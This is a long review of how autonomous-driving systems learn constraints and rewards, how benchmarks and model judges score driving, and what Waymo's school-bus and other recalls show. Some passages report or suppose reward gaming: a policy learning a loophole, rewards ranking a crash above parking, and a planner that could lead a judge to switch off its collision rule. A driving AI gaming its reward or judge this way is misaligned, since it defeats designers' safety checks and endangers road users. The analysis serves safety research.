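The method can also miss real prohibitions. In one of Scobee and Sastry's grids, it did not detect a forbidden diagonal move away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. Similarly, reversing on a motorway rarely helps a driver, so its absence from the demonstrations is weak evidence that it is forbidden. But for a car that has just missed its exit, reversing may be the quickest way to its destination.

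One remedy is regularisation, which discourages large sets of constraints. Scobee and Sastry's program adds one constraint at a time, always the one that rules out the most probability. It stops when the next constraint would bring its predictions closer to the demonstrations by less than a threshold, which the designers again have to choose by hand. The program measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in the grid is minus the logarithm of the chance of taking the side street. Forbidding the school gate reduces the divergence from 2.14 to 0.13, and forbidding the back street removes the remaining 0.13. The program would therefore leave the back street open with a threshold of 0.2 but close it with 0.1, the value that Scobee and Sastry used in their own examples.

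They also tested the program on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, after it had learned a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The program found the obstacle, though not every square of it, and added three constraints where there was no obstacle.

Other researchers estimate how uncertain the constraint is. Liu and colleagues' method, VICRL, learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is in each state. The policy must satisfy constraints drawn from that distribution, so it tends to be cautious where there is little evidence. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets designers choose a confidence level and get a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. These methods make the car more careful about unfamiliar driving, but they do not identify which unfamiliar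 driving is dangerous.

Liu and colleagues also tested VICRL and three other methods on small grids with known constraints. Most of the methods produced policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but in most settings the inferred constraints were too broad, despite regularisation. A car can therefore imitate safe driving well with the wrong cost, and the error may appear only when its task changes.

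### A benchmark on German motorways

A program cannot list every possible trajectory on a real road. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore replaced the list of constraints with a neural network that learns the cost. First, a policy learns to maximise reward under the current cost. The program then raises the cost where that policy goes and the demonstrators do not, and lowers it where the demonstrators go. These two steps repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

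Liu and colleagues tested such methods in a simulator built from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios and had the program control one car in each.

The researchers chose a constraint, used PPO-Lagrangian to train a policy with access to it, and used that policy's driving as the demonstrations for the methods under test. They did not use the recorded drivers because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers were obeying, so the inferred constraints could not have been checked. One constraint limited speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h). The other required at least 20 metres between cars, a gap of only 0.67 seconds at the typical HighD speed of 30 m/s. The researchers had also tried 40 and 60 metres, but then even a policy trained with access to the constraint often left the road to keep its distance.

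| Method | Trips that broke the speed limit | Trips that broke the distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| GACL, which adds a learned penalty to the reward | 14% | 19% |
| BC2L, which classifies driving as demonstrated or generated | 33% | 33% |
| MECL, which uses maximum likelihood | 31% | 41% |
| VICRL, which adds uncertainty | 24% | 31% |

GACL's figures are misleading because it left the road much more often than the others and earned far less reward. VICRL did best among the rest, but it still broke a rule defined by a single number on about a quarter to a third of trips. The methods were also poor at preventing collisions, especially under the distance constraint. These results date from 2022, and newer methods may do better, but they show that realistic traffic is much harder than a grid, even when the demonstrator follows one simple rule.

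Another difficulty is that real drivers sometimes speed and tailgate. In Scobee and Sastry's calculation, a single speeding driver rules out the speed limit as a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues instead learn a soft constraint, which demonstrators have to satisfy only on average. They also used HighD, and their method assigned a high cost to fewer of the demonstrated speeds and gaps than two earlier methods did. This comparison is a useful check for excessive caution, but it does not test whether the cost is high where driving is dangerous.

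### DRIVE and recorded human traffic

In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) learned from real drivers, training on 80% of the 384 trajectories in one recording from inD, a set of drone recordings of urban junctions. They tested the result on other inD traffic, on roundabouts and on motorways.

DRIVE infers a score φ for each change from one moment of driving to the next. It assumes that a human driver makes that change with probability proportional to e^−φ, so a high score means people rarely drive that way. A planner then keeps φ below 0.05 and keeps speed, acceleration and distance to the car in front within hand-written limits.

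This score measures how typical a movement is, not what reward the driver gave up by avoiding alternatives, so by design it marks unusual driving as suspect. The published training objective also treats the normalising term, the counterpart of Z(C), as a constant. If the formula is taken literally, a φ of zero everywhere would fit the data perfectly and forbid nothing. The code may prevent this in a way the formula omits.

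The main reported result is a soft-constraint violation rate of 0.0%. This means that the planner obeyed the constraint DRIVE had learned, not that the constraint was correct. All three rival methods also scored 0.00% on the first inD recording. Collision-constraint violation rates are more informative. For the method listed as "Convex", which appears to be DRIVE, they were 1.18% and 3.31% on two inD recordings, 4.70% on roundabouts and 4.58% on motorways. Geng and colleagues write that DRIVE had the lowest average violation rate across all constraints, but it ranks third of four in their table on both inD recordings.

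The motorway tests also provide little evidence about overtaking. In additional experiments, the hand-written distance rule made overtaking impossible, and the planner found no valid trajectory in about 16% of 1,018 cases.

### Methods not yet tested on driving

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations without trying to identify the constraint. It trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations, and penalises unlikely states. It also discourages the policy from assigning an unfamiliar state a higher expected future reward than the most similar demonstrated state. The policy therefore has much less incentive to take a high-reward shortcut that no demonstrator took.

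SafeQIL was trained on 40 human demonstrations, steered by keyboard, for each of four simulated robot tasks, none of which involved road driving. Its safety costs were between 30% and 92% lower than those of a policy trained on reward alone, but the robots often did their tasks poorly. In a navigation task, SafeQIL earned a reward of 5.3 with a safety cost of 34.2, while the human demonstrators earned 11.4 with a safety cost of zero. In two other tasks, its average reward was below zero.

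Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do infer a constraint, and they generate the missing negative examples in simulation. Their method, called CF-KKT, works as follows:

1. Learn from the demonstrations how the robot moves.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter the actions at random and simulate the result.
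3. Add up the reward, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards.
4. If the total is higher than the demonstrator's, treat the altered stretch as probably forbidden and raise its cost.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the simulation and reward estimates are exact. Any better stretch must then break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. In the road grid, this reasoning would rule out the main street, which is faster than the route people took, but not the slower back street. It would not distinguish the school gate from the bus stop, because the training step raises the average cost of the whole stretch.

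The method also learns from the demonstrated actions. If a slight change to an action would have increased the reward but the demonstrator did not make it, the change would probably have violated the constraint. The "KKT" in the name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which express this balance between reward and constraint mathematically.

In four simulated mazes, the unsafe regions inferred by CF-KKT had an average overlap score of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.43, although it also received data that could include unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints spent 35% to 97% less time in violation than those trained with ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a use for such methods but did not test theirs on driving.

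Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal would be a serious problem on the road. A driver who follows a lorry at 80 km/h may be in no hurry. Overtaking would give a higher reward, so CF-KKT would count the overtake as evidence of a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues expect their own method to make a similar mistake, by learning constraints that make a suboptimal demonstration optimal. Recordings of drivers in a hurry would show that some of these overtakes are acceptable, but those drivers are also more likely to overtake where it is dangerous.

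## Whether written costs rank driving as people do

Collecting labels and demonstrations is worth the effort only if hand-written objectives get something important wrong. A simple way to test an objective is to score two pieces of driving that people would rank without hesitation and check which scores higher. Researchers have applied this test to the rewards used to train driving policies and, more recently, to the scores developers use to compare planners.

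### An audit of published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten had fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a trip.

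They devised eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Result, or an example where the audit gives no count |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for behaviour thought to help, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly used such shaped rewards |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
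| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can a policy learn a loophole? | No catastrophic cases; one racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Is an outcome missing? | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, for example |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
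| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

The shaped rewards included penalties for changing lanes and for getting close to other vehicles. Such hints are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some methods of adding hints provably leave the best policy unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards mentioned such a guarantee or identified which part of the reward was a hint.

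For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, because collisions were impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine scored the crash above staying parked.

The original reward for the CARLA simulator can rank a car that crashes above one that stays parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points when the car is entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for the maximum collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, veers into the other lane and crashes at the halfway point scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A car that stays parked scores 0. The collision weight would have to be about 25 million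 times larger to reverse the order.

A completed trip scores 1,003, so the best policy still arrives safely if it can. But the order of the two bad trips matters when the car cannot be sure of arriving safely. In thick fog, a policy that maximised this reward would always set off, because even a certain crash halfway scores more than staying parked.

More recent rewards can fail the same check. Jaeger and colleagues designed the CaRL reward to avoid the green-light loophole, but a car that crashes halfway through its route still earns up to 50 points for progress and loses only 1 for the collision, while a parked car earns nothing.

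Rewarding progress along the route also ignores a difference that passengers would care about. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and another that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Both cover half the requested distance on average, so they receive the same expected reward for progress. The researchers would much prefer the second service.

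### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the chance that the trip succeeds, and assume that every failed trip ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p for which

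p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked).

Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −90. Then 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, so p is 0.9. At that rate the car completes nine trips for every crash. It covers nine full routes and half of a tenth between collisions, and the general formula is

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

On a 10-kilometre route, this gives 9.5 × 10 = 95 kilometres per collision. A policy that crashed every 100 kilometres would therefore score better than not driving.

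Only two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, and both accepted much more risk than this example. One was for crossing junctions and broke even at 0.11 kilometres per collision. The stricter one came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It broke even with a success rate of 0.9617 on a 40-metre route, or about 1.02 kilometres per collision. (The audit's appendix prints a crash score of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, but its success rate follows from the published reward, which gives about −2,342.)

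For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds drive per police-reported collision. A policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward. The seven rewards that ranked the crash higher set no minimum distance between crashes.

The drunk teenager therefore drives about 2,000 kilometres per collision. To require at least that distance on the 10-kilometre route, the designers in the invented example would have to lower the crash score from −90 to −1,995. Sober drivers of the same age go about 37 times as far between collisions, so matching them would take a penalty about 37 times that size. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that penalties this large make learning very noisy. Such penalties may also teach a policy early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with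 a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the 95-kilometre example would correspond to a limit c_max of one crash in ten trips. Designers would probably notice that this limit is unacceptable, but few people would object to a crash score of −90.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The calculations ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, and some route lengths are guesses. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Most importantly, the rewards came from research prototypes, whose designers adjusted them until the trained policy drove acceptably in a simulator. That process favours reward values that help an untrained policy learn, and it gives designers no reason to ask how often the car may crash. The audit is strong evidence that researchers wrote rewards carelessly, but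 weaker evidence that a careful designer could not write a good one.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money as one way to be more careful. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone costs $11.60, which designers can compare with the value of a passenger's time. This would justify the collision penalty, but it would set a weight for the clearance given to a cyclist only if someone also knew how much each centimetre changes the risk of a death.

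### How benchmarks score driving now

Many developers now compare planners on *NAVSIM*, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. Its 2024 competition attracted 463 entries from 143 teams. A planner receives camera images and proposes a four-second trajectory, which a program simulates and scores with hand-written rules.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the current score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. Leaving aside one adjustment, it is

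EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the ego vehicle is at fault | 0, ½ or 1 |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction | 0, ½ or 1 |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, compared with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed | 0 to 1 |
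| TTC | Keeping an adequate time to collision | 0 or 1 |
| LK | Lane keeping | 0 or 1 |
| HC and EC | Two measures of comfort | 0 or 1 each |

The first four terms multiply the rest, so running a red light reduces the score to zero. Among the other terms, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The benchmark's first version had no terms for traffic lights or lane keeping, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents the newer formula for its own open-source driving software.

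A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. Suppose a van has stopped at the side of a narrow street. In one trajectory the car moves over to pass the van, and in the other it stays in the lane and drives very slowly. Both are safe and comfortable.

| | Moves over | Stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 1 |
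| All other terms | 1 | 1 |
| EPDMS | 13.75/16 = 0.859 | 14.25/16 = 0.891 |

The formula ranks driving slowly behind the van above passing it, though most drivers would pass. Lane keeping has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so moving over lowers the total cost only if it improves progress by more than 0.4.

Cao and colleagues added a filter for such cases. If the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene, the program does not penalise the planner's violation. Here the human would have moved over too, so the first trajectory gets full marks for lane keeping and its score rises to 0.984, which puts the trajectories in the order that people would choose.

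The filter ignores any violation of that rule, even one unrelated to what the human did. If the human moved left around the van, the filter also ignores a planner's drift right towards the pavement. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examined lane-keeping failures that the filter had ignored. The planner stayed within half a metre of the human's path throughout in only 9.1% of them, and 64.0% would still have failed if the check had used the human's path instead of the lane centre. The filter also needs a recording of someone driving through the same scene, which a car on a new trip does not have.

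The main evidence for EPDMS is its agreement with nuPlan's closed-loop score, which comes from a longer simulation where the car keeps reacting to what happens. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners both ways and found that a straight line fitted to EPDMS explained 80% of the variation in the closed-loop score. But nuPlan's score is also a set of hand-written rules, so the comparison does not test whether either score matches human judgement. The researchers also left out lane keeping, traffic lights and one comfort term, because nuPlan does not support them in closed-loop tests.

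*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports a more worrying result from testing a driving program that ignores every other road user. With the standard scoring code and its filter, the program scored 79.6 out of 100 on the benchmark's 12,146 test scenes, while the recorded human driving scored 74.0 and PDM-Closed 67.1. The paper calls this a ranking anomaly and does not conclude that the program is competitive. The scoring code did respond to other road users, since trajectories that stopped to avoid them got better collision scores. Even so, nobody should rely on a score that ranks such a program above human driving to decide which of two planners is safer.

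### Pairs chosen for disagreement

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared EPDMS with human preferences directly. The researchers first scored the trained human drivers in the benchmark's recordings, who averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. The drivers scored near-perfectly on collisions and time to collision and lost most points on progress and lane keeping. In low-scoring scenes, the researchers found drivers moving over for good reasons or slowing down out of caution.

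These averages appear to leave out the filter. Putting the drivers' average marks into the plain formula gives 0.90 for the test scenes, while forgiving their own violations would give about 0.95. This check is approximate because the benchmark multiplies the terms for each scene before averaging. The blind-driving audit gives human driving 74.0 on the same test scenes, so the scoring setup can change a score by more than the gap between good planners. For example, *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.9 for its planner, which looks level with the human drivers' 0.90, but the two scores may not be comparable.

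Song and colleagues then built 5,730 pairs, each with the human's trajectory and an alternative from a large fixed library. In one type of pair, one trajectory kept to the lane and the other made more progress, as with the van. In the other, the trajectories differed only in progress, and the human's was slower. An annotator chose the better trajectory in each of the 1,166 test pairs.

| Type of test pair | Pairs | Annotator preferred the human's trajectory |
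|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (91.7%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60.4%) |

EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The researchers had looked for scenes where it was likely to disagree with people, so this result does not mean that EPDMS ranks most driving wrongly. In the 503 progress-only pairs, the other terms are equal, so EPDMS must rank the faster trajectory higher, and it got 304 of them wrong. Chang and colleagues' rulebook agreed with people on 80.9% of pairs in a dataset that was not selected to make it fail. The two results are compatible because written rules can rank most driving well and still do badly when good driving requires breaking a minor rule or holding back.

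One person, the paper's main author, labelled the whole test set, and the team did not measure whether other people would agree. They discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous to judge. The lane-keeping result would probably hold with other annotators, because few people would crawl behind a stopped van to avoid leaving the lane centre. A second annotator might well have given different answers about how much caution is appropriate, which is a more personal judgement.

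Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters as a judge. It receives images from three forward-facing cameras, a map with both trajectories drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the marks for lane keeping and progress. It writes out its reasoning and then picks a trajectory. The trained judge chose the same trajectory as the annotator on 76.0% of test pairs. Among general models without this training, GPT-5 did so on 55.2% and the judge's base model on 48.0%.

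But a rule that always picked the human's trajectory would have agreed on 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The judge was not told which trajectory was the human's, so it could not apply that rule directly, but it may have learned something close to it. For the lane-keeping pairs in the training set, the researchers labelled the human's trajectory as the better one instead of collecting preferences. GPT-5 labelled the progress-only pairs. A judge trained this way may partly be recognising what recorded human driving looks like, which would make it less useful for comparing two planners when neither drives like a person.

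### Letting a model choose the rules

Code measures distances accurately but cannot determine why a car has left its lane. A vision-language model can help by recognising a construction site, for example, though it may misjudge whether a wheel has crossed a line. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses both. The model takes four video frames and an overhead view, and labels each of seven written rules "useful" or "questionable" for that scene. Code then calculates the score from the useful rules alone.

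In the example of the van, the model should mark lane keeping as questionable. Dropping that term from the earlier formula gives 13.75/14 = 0.982 for the car that moves over and 12.25/14 = 0.875 for the one that stays in its lane. This ranks the two cars in the same order as the benchmark's filter, without a recording of a human driver.

To train the model, the researchers searched for recorded human driving that scored badly under the written rules. Annotators watched 10,732 segments and answered one question about each, whether the driving was reasonable in context. They did not have to judge individual rules. If reasonable driving scored badly under a rule, the training data labelled that rule as questionable for the scene. In all other cases, the rule was labelled as useful.

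Annotators had judged 23.3% of the 1,083 clips in the first test unreasonable. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50%. EPDMS reached 57.7% and the larger version of DriveJudge reached 78.9%. General models without special training were close to guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 48.6% and Gemini 3.1 reached 56.6%, though newer models may do better.

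A comparison using the smaller version of DriveJudge separates the effect of training from the effect of using written rules.

| | Model gives a score directly | Model chooses rules, code gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| Trained on the annotators' labels | 68.7% | 78.0% |

Both changes helped, and combining them worked best. This is good evidence that written rules still add something when a trained model is available. It also suggests that the problem with EPDMS comes more from applying every rule in every scene than from the rules themselves.

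The second test used the DriveCritic pairs, which Sun and colleagues had reduced from 1,166 to 862 by removing those they considered ambiguous. The larger version of DriveJudge agreed with the human label on 82.8% of the pairs, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS.

The published figures suggest that nearly all of the 304 removed pairs were ones that EPDMS got wrong, since it got about 483 pairs right before the removal and about 487 after it. In exactly 304 of the progress-only pairs, the annotator had preferred the slower human, so these may be the pairs that were removed. Another metric's score is consistent with this. That metric measures distance from the human's path, so it always picks the human's trajectory, and it scored 70.53%, or 608 out of 862. The 608 lane-keeping pairs in which the annotator preferred the human would account for all of its correct choices.

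If that is what happened, the faster trajectory was the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair, and a judge could get them all right by always favouring progress. Sun and colleagues say they removed pairs whose trajectories were about equally good, such as creeping forward and standing still. That aim is reasonable, but the removed pairs seem to be those in which a driver held back and the annotator approved, and a safety cost has to get such cases right.

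Most of the success on this test also came from training on similar pairs. Trained only on labels of reasonable and unreasonable driving, the smaller DriveJudge agreed with people on 58.8% of the pairs, barely more than EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on DriveCritic's training pairs, which the researchers had also filtered, raised this to 80.6%. The ability to tell which rules suit a scene therefore did not transfer well to choosing between two trajectories.

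The design has its own safety problem, because the model can switch off any of the seven rules, including the one against collisions. In the full formula, a collision normally multiplies the score by zero, but if the model labels the collision rule questionable, the multiplier becomes 1 and the collision has no effect. The model's instructions describe the collision rule as critical whenever other road users are visible, but the formula does not enforce this. Designers could fix this by keeping the rule always on. A gap in the list of rules is harder to fix. None of the seven covers traffic lights, although the annotators classed running a red light as unreasonable, and the model cannot add a rule.

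The choice of score made little difference to how whole planners ranked. Sun and colleagues scored eight recent planners with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. The scores ranged from 0.818 to 0.865 with EPDMS and from 0.882 to 0.924 with DriveJudge. The order was the same except for two neighbouring planners, whose DriveJudge scores differed by only 0.001. Errors on unusual scenes have little effect on a score averaged over thousands of ordinary ones. They matter more when a planner uses the score to choose its next trajectory, since that choice may depend on a single unusual scene.

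### Checking a judge without the right answers

Knox and colleagues object that checking whether any learned reward is correct would require comparing it with the true reward, and if the true reward were available, nobody would need to learn one. They consider blind trust in a learned reward especially unacceptable where safety is at stake.

As the objection says, agreement with labels cannot prove a judge correct, because annotators can share a mistake. But hand-written scores have the same problem, as the comparison between EPDMS and nuPlan's score showed. Partial checks are also possible without a complete standard of good driving. For example, a score should rank staying parked above crashing. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their own checks to learned rewards.

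A judge should give the same verdict whichever trajectory comes first, and checking this needs no human labels. When Song and colleagues swapped the order, DriveCritic changed its verdict on 18.2% of pairs, so one of its two answers on each of those pairs must have been wrong. It agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of pairs in the original order and 76.5% after the swap. These figures imply that it agreed with the annotator both times on only about 67% of pairs.

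An engineer can read a written rule and find the faulty term, such as the lane-keeping weight in the van example. DriveJudge keeps part of this advantage. Its model makes seven yes-or-no choices per scene, so there are only 128 combinations, and an engineer who disagrees with a score can see which rules produced it. DriveCritic's verdicts come with written explanations, but these can be false. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the explanation was that no vehicle was blocking the road ahead, when one was.

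These checks don't show what would happen if a planner learned to maximise a judge's score, because the researchers tested both judges on trajectories that had not been optimised for that score. A policy in training might find manoeuvres that lead the model to switch off a rule it should have kept. Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a training reward in future, but they have so far tested it only on fixed trajectories, in which the car does not react to what happens next.

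## Whether the list of unsafe manoeuvres can be completed

A designer could easily give DriveJudge the traffic-light rule it lacks, but Chirra and colleagues' argument implies that someone would then notice another gap. Engineers have been compiling lists of dangerous situations for about two decades. Robotaxi recalls now provide another kind of evidence, because they record what a heavily tested system still got wrong in daily traffic.

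### Catalogues of crashes and skills

Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, sorted American crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. They grouped the roughly six million police-reported crashes of 2004 that involved a car, van or other light vehicle into 37 scenarios. In one scenario the vehicle ahead has stopped, and in another a driver changes lanes into a vehicle travelling the same way. The researchers wanted to help developers of crash-avoidance systems decide which kinds of crash to work on first.

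The typology covers six million crashes with only 37 scenarios because each scenario is broad. A planner cannot work out from a lane-change scenario which lane changes to avoid. The typology also leaves out everything that did not end in a crash. If a car drives past a stopped school bus while children are getting off and hits nobody, the data do not include that manoeuvre.

A list of skills can include such cases. California PATH, a transport research programme at Berkeley, drew up 28 "behavioural competencies" that an automated vehicle should have. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, included them in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles as a minimum set to test. Waymo's 2017 safety report repeated the 28 and added 19 more. PATH's list already included responding to roadworks and obeying a police officer who is directing traffic, and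 Waymo later issued recalls over both.

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, for example because a sensor cannot detect objects through spray or the designers did not foresee a situation. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not attempt a complete list, and it gives no size for the unknown hazardous category because nobody can count scenarios they have not thought of.

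How fast such a search progresses depends on how the unknown dangers are distributed, as Koopman (2018) argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. The invented figures below compare two fleets whose engineers permanently fix each kind of danger the first time it appears.

| | Few common dangers | Many rare dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unknown danger | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million km | 10 billion km |
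| Dangerous events at the start | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Kinds found after 10 million km | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Rate of dangerous events afterwards | close to zero | 99.9% of the starting rate |

Both fleets start with the same rate of dangerous events. The engineers soon finish the list for the first fleet, but in the second they fix about a hundred problems and the cars are hardly any safer. The record of a real fleet can help engineers judge which of the two it resembles, because failures would tend to recur in the first and be new each time in the second.

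### School buses

In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update their software remotely, so a software recall doesn't require taking the cars to a workshop.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car going round a stopped bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*,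 2026).

Waymo announced a recall in early December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, defended the company's record on pedestrian injuries but accepted that its "behavior should be better". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives the company's explanation of the cause. The software included features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused illegal passing until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle,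 and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

A change in prediction can have this effect. Suppose the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 10, and the penalty for blocking a priority vehicle is 20 times the predicted probability that the vehicle is trying to move.

| Predicted probability that the bus is trying to move | Cost of waiting | Cost of driving on | Choice |
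|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, before the update | 2 | 10 | Wait |
| 0.7, after the update | 14 | 10 | Drive on |

The school-bus rule is present throughout, and its weight never changes. Waymo has not published its planner's costs, so the real mechanism may differ, but the company described its fix as a matter of priority. The new software does not rank moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for the bus. Putting the school-bus rule higher in a rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues propose would have the same effect, whatever the predicted probability.

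Even with a complete list of rules, designers would still have to decide what a car should do when two rules conflict. For example, a car may have stopped for a school bus when an ambulance comes up behind it. Chang and colleagues' 19 rules form 171 pairs, and the 47 competencies in Waymo's safety report form 1,081. Ranking the rules in a single order would settle every pair, but Chang and colleagues found that the order people prefer depends on the scene.

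Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating an incident with an Austin school bus eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

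The fix could have worked even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query opened about fifty weeks after that. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three quarters. NHTSA marks its total count as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The company itself reported that no citation followed the first known event, on 22 September 2025.

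Waymo's cars still passed school buses after the fix, so correcting one cause did not stop the behaviour completely. Other causes may have existed before the August release. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that cars had passed them before, though less often. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the change in prediction cannot explain any that took place before August.

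### Floodwater, roadworks and police officers

School buses were one of several problems. An earlier recall, in May 2025, concerned collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The table lists the recalls from December 2025 onwards.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
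| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Where and when the cars may drive, while it develops a final remedy |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software and operating procedures |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Suspended freeway driving, while it develops a remedy |
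| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software |

The flood recall followed a single event on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car had detected floodwater that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The company then added weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

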